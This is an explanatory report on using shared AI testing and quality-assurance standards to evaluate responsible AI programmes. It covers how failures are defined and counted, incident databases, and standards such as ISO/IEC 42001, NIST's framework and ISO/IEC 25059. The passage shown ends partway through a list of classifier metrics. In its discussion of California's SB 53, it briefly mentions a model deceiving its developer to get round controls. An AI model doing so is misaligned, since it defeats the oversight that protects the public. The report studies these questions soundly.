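# Standards for AI testing and quality assurance as a way to evaluate responsible AI programmes

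## The proposal and the argument behind it

A responsible AI programme is the set of policies, roles, reviews, tools and monitoring that an organisation uses to try to keep its AI systems from doing harm or failing. A failure here is any occasion when an AI system in use does not do what it should, even if it harms no one and no one notices. Companies that run such programmes can usually describe the work involved, such as training staff, reviewing systems and delaying launches, but they can rarely say how many failures the programme prevented. To do so, they would need to count the failures that happened and credibly estimate how many would have happened without the programme.

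One proposed remedy is a set of shared standards for testing AI systems and assuring their quality. If organisations all measured failures in the same way, both before and after setting up a responsible AI programme, the results ought to show what difference the programme makes. This argument depends on assumptions that were not stated in the discussion where it appeared.

### The panel of 2022

In the autumn of 2022 *MIT Sloan Management Review*, a management magazine, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy, asked 20 experts to react to the claim that mature responsible AI (RAI) programmes minimise AI system failures. The magazine's article *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures* reports that 17 agreed or strongly agreed. The vote records professional opinion, and the article quotes no failure counts from any panellist. Several of the supporters it quotes lead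 AI or AI ethics work at large companies (Salesforce, H&M, eBay), so they were partly judging their own field.

Midway through, the article proposes that standards for AI testing and quality assurance would help organisations evaluate how far their programmes minimise failures. In support, it first cites Philip Dawson, head of policy at the firm Armilla AI, who held that because of superficial testing, most AI projects either fail in development or risk real harm after release. It then cites Jaya Kolhatkar, chief data officer at Hulu, who wanted a mechanism that catches failures faster and a strong quality assurance programme. The proposal goes further than these comments, because Dawson and Kolhatkar recommended testing as a way to prevent failures, while the article recommends it as a way to measure how many failures a programme prevents. A quick check that catches an embarrassing error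 the day before launch is useful for prevention even if nobody could use the result to estimate the error rate over the following year.

Ashley Casovan, then executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, voted "Strongly agree" but qualified her answer. In her full reply, on her *Responsible AI / Panelist* page at MIT Sloan Management Review, she agrees in theory but says that without a globally adopted definition or standard framework for responsible AI, the answer should be "It depends". Her doubt is about what counts as a programme. Two companies may both claim a mature one when the first reviews its data, its models and the setting in which people use them, and the second circulates a policy document. A testing standard would let both companies measure their failures, but it would not show what either had done about them.

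Three panellists did not agree, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Dawson neither agreed nor disagreed, because organisations had begun investing in policies and training but a large gap remained in testing frameworks and tools. Brian Yutko, a chief engineer at Boeing, cast the same vote. He said that programmes may remove some unintended behaviours from certain learned models, but he thought other factors would determine whether a company succeeds in automating a function. Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist at UNICEF, disagreed, though his view was closer to the majority's than his vote suggests. He said that mature programmes help to "reduce" failures but objected to "minimise", since a responsibly built system can still fail because of the limits of its algorithms, badly scoped goals or trouble connecting it to other systems. If failures have so many other causes, they can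 also rise or fall during a programme for reasons other than the programme itself.

In his reply to MIT Sloan Management Review, Richard Benjamins, then chief AI and data strategist at Telefónica, agreed with the statement but cautioned that detecting a likely failure does not prevent it. The organisation still has to act, he wrote, and even a mature programme does not guarantee that it will when the failure is "beneficial for the business model". For example, a chatbot that wrongly tells customers their refund period has expired saves its owner money. The owner therefore has a reason not to fix the fault, and a further reason not to classify it as one when failures are counted.

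### The terms, with one chatbot as the example

Suppose an online shop's website has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the chatbot fails if it tells a customer 60. The shop's responsible AI programme might consist of a named manager responsible for the chatbot, a review before each new version goes live, a rule about which customer data it may use, and a weekly check of complaints. Larger programmes cover more. BCG lists six elements of a mature programme: an inventory of systems and their risks, governance, reviews whose depth depends on the risk, controls over software development, test and evaluation, and monitoring with a response plan.

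*Testing* means running or examining a system to find out whether it meets stated criteria. The shop's staff might ask the chatbot 500 prepared refund questions and mark the answers against the returns policy. *Quality assurance* covers all the planned activities, including testing, that aim to give confidence that a system will meet its requirements. For the chatbot, these would include checking that it uses the current returns policy, deciding who may approve an update, and training the people who mark the answers.

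Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it serves its intended use. Suppose the shop's specification requires the chatbot to state the 30-day limit correctly, and it always does. The chatbot passes verification. Suppose also that most customers who ask about refunds bought something in a sale, where a 14-day limit applies, and that whoever wrote the specification forgot about sales. The chatbot then misleads most customers who ask about refunds, and only validation would reveal the problem.

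A *standard* is a published document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements, definitions or methods. Much of the argument about AI testing concerns the difference between two types. A *process standard* specifies how an organisation should work, but not what results its systems must achieve. It would require the shop to test the chatbot before release, keep the results and name someone to sign them off, but the shop could comply even if the chatbot got one answer in ten wrong. A *measurement standard* specifies what to measure, how to measure it and how to report the result. For the chatbot, it would specify how many questions to ask, where they come from, who marks the answers, what counts as a wrong answer, and whether the shop reports errors per thousand questions or per thousand customers.

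*Conformity assessment* is a check, often by an outside body, that an organisation or product meets a standard's requirements, and it can lead to a certificate. The assessor needs a standard to check against, and much of AI has had none. In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review's panel considered AI tools that companies buy from outside suppliers. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, argued in the magazine's *Responsible AI at Risk* that certifying such tools as responsible would require minimum standards that did not yet exist.

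Committees of specialists from companies, governments, universities and consumer groups write most standards. They work under national bodies or international ones such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE. Government agencies also publish guidance. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, advises that an organisation's AI policies should reflect an understanding of the metrics and tests behind them. ISO, IEEE and NIST cannot pass laws, so a company may ignore their documents unless its customers expect it to follow them or a contract, regulator or statute requires it to.

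A company may also choose which standards to follow. In October 2024, 72% of MIT Sloan Management Review's panel disagreed that international codes and standards were aligned well enough for global companies to put responsible AI requirements into effect. In the magazine's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies Serious About Responsible AI*, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that the bodies share no common language and have no agreed definitions of even basic terms such as fairness and safety. He worried that organisations would "simply pick the standards they like". An unnamed executive in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* contrasted this with accounting, where auditors know how to examine a financial statement because companies prepare it under generally accepted principles, which have no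 counterpart for algorithmic systems.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the case for using shared standards to evaluate responsible AI programmes has four premises:

1. Organisations can define failures alike and count them alike.
2. Results on tests predict failures in use.
3. Results are comparable over time and between organisations.
4. An organisation can credit a fall in failures to its programme.

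From these it follows that shared standards for testing and quality assurance would let organisations find out how far their programmes reduce failures.

The following figures for the shop are invented to illustrate what each premise contributes. In the year before the programme began, the chatbot held 200,000 conversations, and staff who read all of them found wrong answers in 1,000 of them, a failure rate of 5 per thousand. In the year after, it held 300,000 conversations and staff counted 900 wrong answers, or 3 per thousand. At the old rate there would have been 1,500 that year, so the manager tells the board that the programme prevented 600 failures.

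That figure assumes staff counted the same thing in both years. In the second year, they may have stopped reading conversations and counted complaints instead. If customers complain about 60% of wrong answers, then 900 complaints mean 1,500 wrong answers, so the rate did not change and the programme prevented nothing.

Reading every conversation is also expensive. Under a testing standard, the shop would more likely ask the chatbot, say, 10,000 prepared questions before each release. If it gets 50 wrong before the programme and 30 wrong after, the rates are again 5 and 3 per thousand. But these rates translate into 600 prevented failures only if the prepared questions resemble what customers ask, in kind and in proportion. A shop that reads its conversations doesn't need this assumption. It needs a standards body to provide a rule for counting failures in use, and a standard for tests adds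 little to its evaluation.

The shop can compare its failure rate from one year to the next only if the chatbot's work has stayed much the same. If the chatbot took over simple parcel-tracking questions in the second year, the rate would fall even if its answers about refunds had not improved. Comparing the shop with a competitor requires more, because a rival that reports 2 failures per thousand may have a better programme or may sell goods that people seldom return. Unless results from different companies are comparable, each evaluation is a finding about one company, and nobody can use it to judge which kinds of programme work.

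The programme may also not deserve all the credit for the fall in failures. The shop probably did not build the model behind its chatbot. BCG (2023) reported from that year's survey that more than half of organisations rely exclusively on AI tools from outside suppliers, and that such tools account for 55% of AI failures. Suppose the supplier replaced the model during the second year, and the new model alone would have brought the rate down to 3.5 per thousand. There would then have been 1,050 failures without the programme, so the programme prevented 150, a quarter of the number the manager gave the board. The reservations of Yutko and Vosloo concern this problem. Casovan's does too, because even a correct figure of 150 is of little use to another company until it knows what the shop's "programme" consisted of.

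Many practical questions can be answered without all four premises. A shop that only wants to know whether its own chatbot is getting worse needs a consistent way of counting and a fair comparison from year to year. It doesn't need to compare itself with other firms or use a shared standard, since any private rule will do if staff keep to it. If it wants to know whether its programme is responsible for the trend, it has to add the premise about credit, but it still doesn't need anyone else's figures. A buyer choosing between two suppliers' chatbots must be able to compare them and trust that their test results carry over to real customers, but doesn't need to know why one product is better. An auditor who checks that the shop ran the tests it promised and kept the records relies on none of the four premises. A process standard is enough for that, so a certificate of good process can be sound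 without providing any information about failures.

### How companies stand now

Most companies' programmes are not yet developed enough for these distinctions to matter. BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* completed their latest survey in 2025, with 1,221 respondents from 70 countries and 29 industries. BCG reports that 85% were implementing responsible AI, compared with 52% that had a programme in 2022, while the share with fully mature frameworks rose only from 16% to 25%. Companies had concentrated on policies and training, while testing and evaluation were often underdeveloped or missing. The academic survey *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) also found a gap between what organisations plan for responsible AI and what they carry out.

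The trend in the BCG figures deserves some caution. *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2023) noted that different people answered the surveys behind the maturity index in 2022 and 2023, and the same is probably true of 2025. BCG also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, since it advises companies on AI and recommends two of its own testing tools in the same article. *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022) used a clustering algorithm to sort companies by how widely they had deployed their programme and how many elements and topics it covered. The sorting did not take failures into account, so a "mature" rating does not show that a company's systems fail less.

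In the 2025 survey, nearly a third of the programmes were less than a year old, and another 40% were between one and three years old. Most companies therefore probably started recently enough to have counted their failures beforehand, but those that did not have no baseline to compare against. When asked who holds their organisation to account for its use of AI, 87% of respondents named internal entities and 7.5% named external regulators. The demand for evidence that a programme works therefore comes mostly from people inside the organisation, who could rely for a while on its own records. Outsiders need figures they can compare across firms, but they are in a weaker position to insist on them.

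The nearest thing to a published answer is a BCG figure. In September 2022, Mills, Singer and colleagues wrote in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk* that companies which put the growth of their responsible AI programme ahead of the growth of their AI experience nearly 30% fewer failures. Mills told CIO Dive that the comparison was between companies with mature AI and a leading programme and companies with mature AI alone. Both descriptions compare different companies, so something else about the more careful ones may explain the gap. The figure also relies on what executives reported. Mills and colleagues concede that companies without a programme may not know whether they have had a failure, which would make the true benefit, if there is one, larger than 30%. The underlying counts are also inconsistent. Renieris and colleagues put the share of respondents whose organisation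 had experienced an AI failure at nearly a quarter, while the panel article that followed within months put it at 70%.

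## What counts as an AI failure and how failures are counted

To find out whether a responsible AI programme reduces failures, an organisation has to decide what a failure is, find the ones that occur, and compare their number with how much people use the system. Companies seldom publish how they do this, but public databases of AI incidents publish their rules, which differ from one database to another.

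### From fault to harm

Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, but nobody updates the document the chatbot takes its answers from. The old document is a *fault*, a defect that can make the system go wrong. A *failure* occurs each time a customer asks about returns and the chatbot answers "60 days". *Harm* is the resulting loss or injury, as when a customer sends goods back on day 45 and gets no refund. If an employee spots the wrong answer and warns the customer in time, the event is a *near miss*, meaning that only luck or someone's intervention prevented harm. A *hazard* is anything that could plausibly lead to harm, so the outdated document is a hazard from the day the policy changes. An *incident* is a recorded failure or misuse that caused or nearly caused harm.

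Suppose 400 customers ask about returns before anyone corrects the document, and 25 lose money. The engineers record one failure because they log faults. The complaints desk records 25 if everyone who lost money complains. Someone who reads every conversation records 400. All three totals are correct, so if a standard required only "the number of failures", companies would count in different ways.

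Harm can also occur when no AI system has failed. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, describes three incidents from 2025. In one, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic language shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. The other two were frauds in which the AI tools seem to have done what their users wanted. Criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to win his fans' trust, and others set up copies of a bankrupt fabric retailer's website to collect card details. The maker of a video tool might still count such misuse as a failure if it had meant the tool to refuse. The retailer could have run an excellent responsible AI programme and still not have prevented the fraud that used its name.

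### Two definitions and four hard cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, collects cases that people submit and human editors review. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases automatically from the news. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions behind them. For the AIID, an incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". For the OECD, it is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

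- injury or other damage to the health of a person or group
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The AIID therefore accepts allegations and harm that almost happened, while the OECD's wording requires actual harm. Neither definition covers a wrong answer that could not have hurt anyone, although such an answer is still a failure. The two definitions also give different results in less obvious cases.

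| Case | Is it a failure? | Is it an AIID incident? | Is it an OECD incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate but biased ranking of job applicants | Depends on what the employer required | Yes, if someone alleges harm | Yes, if it violates rights or labour law |
| A correct refusal that annoys a user | No | No | No |
| A dangerous answer that nobody acts on | Yes | Possibly, as near harm | No |
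| A wrong answer that saves the company money | Yes | Yes, if someone alleges harm | Arguable when the loss is small |

In one example, an employer's software accurately predicts how long job applicants will stay and ranks them on that basis. It places women lower because women have tended to leave this employer sooner, perhaps because of how managers treated them. The software meets its specification if the employer asked only for accuracy, but every such ranking is a failure if the employer also required equal treatment. Under the OECD's definition, whether a ranking counts as an incident depends largely on the law, so the same software could cause incidents in one country and none in another. An employer filling in a monthly return would have to guess what a court would decide.

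A correct refusal that annoys a customer is easy to classify but hard to keep out of the failure count. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer on day 31 that the 30-day return period is over, the customer may complain anyway, and a shop that counts complaints will record a failure. Someone has to check complaints against the returns policy to distinguish this one from a complaint about a wrongful refusal on day 29.

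In the third case, a customer asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the chatbot wrongly says yes, but the customer decides not to mix them. Leaving such events out of the count makes a programme much harder to evaluate. The same answer given to a thousand customers might injure one person or nobody, largely by chance, so a company that counts only injuries will have very few events to help it judge whether its programme works.

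Benjamins warned about profitable failures. When a shop's chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, customers who believe it have no reason to complain, so nobody makes the allegation that would bring the case to the AIID. A counting rule can make such failures harder for the shop to leave out if it defines a wrong answer as one that contradicts the published policy and assigns the marking to someone whose pay does not depend on revenue.

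AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, includes events that could cause harm in its definition of an incident, but only if the event "becomes public". A company could therefore reduce its incident count under this definition by keeping incidents secret.

Laws tend to define narrower categories. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report one within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, also covers some events that have harmed nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier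 version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the state later adopted California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these laws defines "incident" in general. The shop's chatbot could misquote the return period thousands of times without anyone having to report it under the Californian or New York law, and probably under the European one. Regulators' totals will therefore include few of the everyday failures that most programmes deal with.

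### Seventy per cent or a quarter

Company surveys may not overcome the databases' limits, because the two conflicting figures from BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* are hard to interpret. The lower one, nearly a quarter, comes from the global survey that Renieris and colleagues published in September 2022, and covers everything from "mere lapses in technical performance" to outcomes that put people at risk. According to BCG's press release, *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022), the sample consisted of 1,093 executives in 22 industries and 96 countries, all from organisations with annual revenue above $100 million.

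The 70% figure comes from that autumn's panel article, in which MIT Sloan Management Review describes it as the share of respondents to "our global survey" who acknowledged at least one AI system failure to date. The article does not give the survey's date, the number of respondents or the wording of the question. Renieris and colleagues also omit the wording, although their notes include the question they used to sort companies by how widely they had adopted AI.

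A broader definition of failure probably doesn't explain the difference, because the lower figure already includes minor technical lapses. The two figures may be percentages of different groups. If "nearly a quarter" means 24%, about 262 of the 1,093 executives reported a failure. For those 262 to be 70% of a group, the group would have to number about 375. The article would then have left out two-thirds of the respondents, perhaps those who did not know or whose organisation had no AI in use, but it mentions no such exclusion. BCG and the magazine also ran separate surveys in Africa and China, but the article refers to the global one.

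The gap could also come from a mistake in the article. If 24% reported a failure and 70% reported none, the remaining 6% could be people who did not know, but only the arithmetic supports this explanation. The two organisations have not published enough to explain the gap.

Even with an explanation, neither figure would help to evaluate a programme. A company with one failure in ten years and a company with one every hour would both answer yes, and a company that has had a failure would have to keep answering yes however good its programme became. The results also depend on how failure is defined. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, using the OECD's harm-based definition, only 8% of organisations reported an incident.

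### Why the public totals are not failure rates

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, after staying below 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month, almost as many as the AIID recorded in all of 2025. Much of the difference comes from how they collect cases. The monitor's software searches news in many languages, while the AIID's editors work more slowly and produce better records, but lean towards English-language media and prominent cases.

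Both series rise steeply, but this does not show that AI systems fail more often than they did. Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of use, such as conversations held, decisions made or miles driven, and neither database has one. The AIID's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If use of AI systems doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by about 22%, but if use grew by only a quarter, incidents per use rose by about 24%.

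The choice of measure matters inside a company too. Suppose the shop's chatbot gets one answer in a thousand wrong. If customers start asking eight questions per conversation instead of four, wrong answers per thousand conversations rise from 4 to 8, although the chatbot's accuracy has not changed.

Press coverage also affects the totals. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and represented each by one media article. Cases enter such collections mainly because somebody thought them worth publishing. The totals can therefore grow because journalists become more interested in AI, or shrink because chatbots' mistakes are no longer news. If an insurer's faulty claims software underpays thousands of people by a few dollars each,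 the failure may never be recorded.

The databases also have no agreed unit for counting failures. The same event can have an entry in all three, so adding their totals would count it more than once. Within a single database, editors must decide whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count harm from one model that affects many people or many separate installations. Stanford HAI describes the Grok episode as one incident, although users shared many offensive outputs.

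The totals for past years also change as editors add cases. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission*, published in December 2025, put the increase in AIID cases from 2024 to 2025 at 21%. For the same database and years, BCG's article on the 2025 survey gives 51%, and Stanford HAI's figures work out at 55%. The December report appeared before the year's cases were complete, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Anyone who uses these totals as a baseline should record the date they read them.

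Finally, a count of failures gives a death the same weight as an embarrassing reply. A *severity scale*, which sorts events by how bad they are, would separate them, but AI has no agreed scale. Sidhu and colleagues found that the main reporting frameworks are all meant to quantify severity but do not use the same dimensions. The framework from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes whether the harm can be put right and how often it occurs.

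The omission can reverse a conclusion. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave 1,000 wrong answers in 200,000 conversations before the programme and 900 in 300,000 afterwards. Suppose 20 of the earlier wrong answers and 60 of the later ones each cost a customer more than $100. The rate of wrong answers per conversation fell by 40%, but the rate of expensive ones doubled. A board that saw only the overall rate would conclude that the programme was working.

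### Categories and forms

Researchers have also proposed several ways to classify incidents. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records what a system was for, which technique it used and what went wrong technically. CSET's taxonomy classifies the harm. The AIID makes both available, along with others, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues consider this variety less of a problem than conflicting definitions, because causes and harms are separate things and a database can record both. That seems right for research on incidents. They also raise a difficulty for anyone comparing two periods. A taxonomy of techniques drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the categories makes them useful again, but the new counts can't then be compared with those from earlier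 years.

Reporting forms differ as well. The European Commission's template asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection without formally defining them, so the end date could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If the shop's chatbot starts giving wrong answers in March, staff notice in May and engineers fix the problem in June, three companies with the same experience could put the incident in three different months in their monthly counts. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each piece of information as known, estimated or unknown, which would at least show readers how far to trust it.

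### Failures that nobody notices

Even if everyone agreed on definitions, failures that nobody finds would go uncounted. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study covers only detected incidents, so it does not show how many went undetected. Sidhu and colleagues also read the published safety frameworks of 11 leading AI developers. Six explicitly described monitoring their systems' outputs, while the other five were ambiguous or made only general commitments. The developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders cannot assume that they all detect failures equally well.

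This matters because responsible AI programmes usually try to prevent failures and improve detection at the same time. Consider a company whose AI system fails 100 times a month, and whose staff notice 30% of the failures. Its programme then halves the failures and raises the share that staff notice to 80%.

| Per month | Before the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occur | 100 | 50 |
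| Share that staff notice | 30% | 80% |
| Failures on record | 30 | 40 |

In this company, recorded failures rise by a third while actual failures fall by half, so a manager who looked only at the records might cancel a programme that was working. The number of recorded failures equals the number that occur multiplied by the share that staff notice, so any share above 60% would have hidden the improvement completely.

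The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the company leaves its AI system unchanged but starts cutting managers' bonuses for each recorded failure. Staff become reluctant to report, and the share of failures recorded drops from 30% to 15%. The company now records 15 failures a month instead of 30, so it appears to have halved its failures even though the actual number has not changed.

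Differences in detection may also affect BCG's figure of nearly 30% fewer failures, since Mills and colleagues say that failures at the more careful companies tend to be discovered sooner.

### Estimating what was missed

A company can estimate how many failures it overlooks by using a method from software testing, where engineers plant known faults in a program and count how many their colleagues find. The company in the example could add 100 wrong answers to the transcripts that its reviewers check, without showing them to any customer. If the reviewers find 80, they catch about 80% of errors, so the company can estimate that about 50 failures occurred (40 on record ÷ 0.8). With 100 planted errors, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of roughly 46 to 56.

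The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too obvious and reviewers find 95 of them, the company will conclude that only 42 failures occurred. The method also leaves out complaints, since customers never see the planted answers. It works best when reviewers find nearly all the failures that the company records.

A random audit does not depend on the detection share. Suppose a system handles 20,000 conversations a month, and staff pick 2,000 at random and check each one carefully, whether or not anybody complained. If they find 5 failures, the estimate for the whole month is 50. This estimate is imprecise because failures are rare. A sample with 5 failures could easily come from a month with anything from about 16 to 117, so a single audit cannot distinguish a company with 50 failures a month from one with 100. If the company repeats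 the audit every month for a year, it will check 24,000 conversations and should find about 60 failures at the lower rate or 120 at the higher one, a large enough difference to distinguish the two rates.

The third method uses two ways of detecting failures and looks at how far they overlap. Ecologists call it *capture and recapture* and use it to estimate animal populations: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the company's automated monitor finds 30 failures in a month and customer complaints reveal 25, with 15 on both lists. Complaints picked up 15 of the monitor's 30, or half. If they pick up half of all failures, the 25 they revealed imply a total of 50:

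estimated failures = (30 × 25) ÷ 15 = 50

The two lists together contain 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different failures, so about 10 escaped both.

This calculation assumes that the monitor and the customers find failures independently, but they often will not, because both tend to catch glaring errors. If that raises the overlap to 20, the lists contain 35 different failures and the formula gives 37.5, so the company believes it missed two or three when it missed 15. If staff instead correct the errors that the monitor flags before customers notice them, the overlap might drop to 10, and the estimate would rise to 75. Some failures may escape both methods. A customer who believes a wrongful refusal won't complain, and a monitor that checks answers against an outdated policy won't flag it.

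The random audit is usually the best choice for evaluating a programme, because the result does not depend on staff becoming more alert or more willing to report. It can also provide a baseline retrospectively. A shop that has kept last year's transcripts can sample transcripts from both years, mix them, and have the same people mark them under the same rule without knowing which year each came from. Privacy rules may prevent this, since the shop may have had to delete the transcripts or remove details the markers need. An audit of transcripts will also miss failures that become visible only later, such as a promised refund that never arrives.

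### The minimum for a shared count

A shared standard has to specify at least five points for two companies' figures to be comparable. The right-hand column gives examples of what the shop might write.

| What the standard must settle | Possible entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Definition | A conversation in which the chatbot contradicts the published returns or delivery policy, whether or not the customer acts on it. Repeats within a conversation count once. |
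| Severity scale | Level 1: no loss. Level 2: a loss of up to $100. Level 3: a larger loss. Level 4: injury or exposure of personal data. |
| Measure of use | Conversations in which the chatbot answers at least one question about returns or delivery. |
| Detection method | A random audit of 2,000 such conversations a month, marked by staff outside the sales team, with the margin of error stated. |
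| Reporting period | The calendar month in which the chatbot gave the answer. The shop publishes the figure 60 days later and lists any corrections separately. |

The AIID and the OECD's monitor each provide a definition, but neither measures how much AI systems are used, and the share of failures each one detects is unknown. A company that settles all five will sometimes need to change one, for example when it gives the chatbot new tasks. It then has to re-mark a sample of old conversations under the new rule or start a new series.

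## What published standards ask organisations to do

An organisation that wants to measure its AI failures consistently can choose from a growing number of published standards and official drafts. Some cover how to manage AI work, while others list the qualities a product should have or explain how to plan its tests. An organisation can follow one document without the rest.

Suppose an employer receives thousands of applications a year for warehouse jobs. Its software team has built a tool that reads each CV and recommends an interview or a rejection, and recruiters usually follow the recommendation. The tool fails when it recommends rejecting a suitable applicant or interviewing an unsuitable one. Each document would require something different of this employer.

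### Managing the organisation

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation directs its AI work. To meet them, the employer would have to decide which AI systems these arrangements cover, adopt an AI policy, assess the CV tool's risks and its possible effects on applicants, monitor how the arrangements work, and correct any problems. An annex lists controls, such as checking a system before release and keeping logs of its use. The employer would also have to record which controls it applies and justify leaving any out.

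Outside firms audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue certificates. Their auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. For the CV tool, an auditor would probably ask for:

- the AI policy, with evidence that senior managers approved it and that staff know about it
- the risk assessment, and a separate assessment of how the tool could affect applicants
- the employer's criteria for releasing the tool, the test results, and the name of the person who approved the release
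- monitoring records since the release, including what staff did when they found an error
- reports of the employer's internal audits, and minutes of the meetings where managers discussed them.

Suppose the employer decided that the tool must recognise at least 70% of suitable applicants. If the tool recognised only 65% in tests and a manager released it without recording a reason, the auditor could report a *nonconformity*, a failure to meet a requirement. The same tool would have met the criterion if the employer had set it at 60%.

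NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics, but it is voluntary and NIST does not issue certificates for it. Its four functions are Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying the context in which people use a system and the risks that follow), Measure (assessing those risks) and Manage (responding to them).

The Measure function has four parts. The employer would choose methods and metrics for the most important risks, and write down any risks it cannot or will not measure. It would then evaluate the tool for qualities such as reliability, security, privacy and fairness. After release, it would track known risks and look for new ones, partly by giving applicants a way to report problems and appeal. Finally, it would check whether its measurements are useful, with help from people who know recruitment.

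If the employer tracks the share of suitable applicants that the tool recognises, an internal auditor working from the Measure function would therefore expect results for different groups of applicants, a note explaining why the employer chose that metric, and some involvement by assessors who did not build the tool. The last part of Measure also includes documenting measurable improvements or declines in performance, using data from the field. This comes close to the before-and-after comparison that the proposal needs, although each organisation decides what to compare.

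### The qualities of the product

A well-managed organisation can still build a poor tool, so other standards deal with the product itself. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a *quality model*, an organised list of characteristics for judging an AI system. It extends ISO's general model for software, which covers characteristics such as security, usability and ease of maintenance. The characteristics that matter most for AI translate into questions about the CV tool.

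| Characteristic | Question about the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | How often does it make the right recommendation? |
| Functional adaptability | Does it learn accurately from new data, such as applications for a new type of job? |
| Robustness | Is it still correct when a CV has an unusual layout? |
| Transparency | Do recruiters and applicants receive suitable information about it? |
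| User controllability | Can a recruiter overrule a recommendation in time? |
| Intervenability | Can an operator step in before the tool causes harm? |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Does it limit wider risks, such as unequal treatment of women? |

The employer needs measures to answer these questions with numbers. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, explains how the quality model fits with its companion documents, which give guidance on evaluating AI systems and rating the results. Under these standards, an organisation may define its own measures and rating method. The result can be pass or fail, which is enough for certification, or a score, which Trenta considers more useful to industry and users.

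One scoring method divides each measurement by the best value on record for that measure, multiplies the result by a weight for the characteristic it belongs to, and adds everything up:

quality score = sum of (weight × measurement ÷ best value)

Suppose the employer compares two versions of the CV tool on correctness and robustness. Version A recognises 75% of suitable applicants, the best result so far, but keeps its recommendation in 72% of cases when a CV's layout changes. Version B recognises 60% and keeps its recommendation in 90% of cases, also the best so far. Dividing each result by the best so far gives A 1.0 for correctness and 0.8 for robustness, and B 0.8 and 1.0.

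If correctness has a weight of 0.7 and robustness 0.3, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.86. If the weights are reversed, B scores 0.94 and A scores 0.86. Which version scores higher therefore depends on which characteristic the employer thinks matters more. Trenta concludes that an organisation can always rate a product against targets it sets itself, but comparing different products is hard even when they perform the same task.

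### Measuring a classifier

ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, is closer to a measurement standard. *AI at work* (2021), a study of how technical standards might reduce safety and discrimination risks in employment, described its purpose while a committee was still preparing it. The standard was meant to specify methods for measuring how well machine learning models perform *classification*, which means assigning each item to a category, as the CV tool does when it sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject".

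The usual starting point is a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares a system's answers with the correct ones. Suppose experienced recruiters have marked 1,000 past applicants as suitable or unsuitable, and the employer runs the tool on the same CVs.

| | Tool recommends interview | Tool recommends rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 90 | 710 | 800 |
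| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The tool made 140 mistakes, 50 of one kind and 90 of the other. Five common measures summarise the table in different ways:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all recommendations that were right: (150 + 710) ÷ 1,000 = 86%.
- *Precision* is the share of recommended applicants who were suitable: 150 ÷ 240 = 62.5%.
- *Recall* is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommended: 150 ÷ 200 = 75%.
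- *Specificity* is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool rejected: 710 ÷ 800 = 89%.
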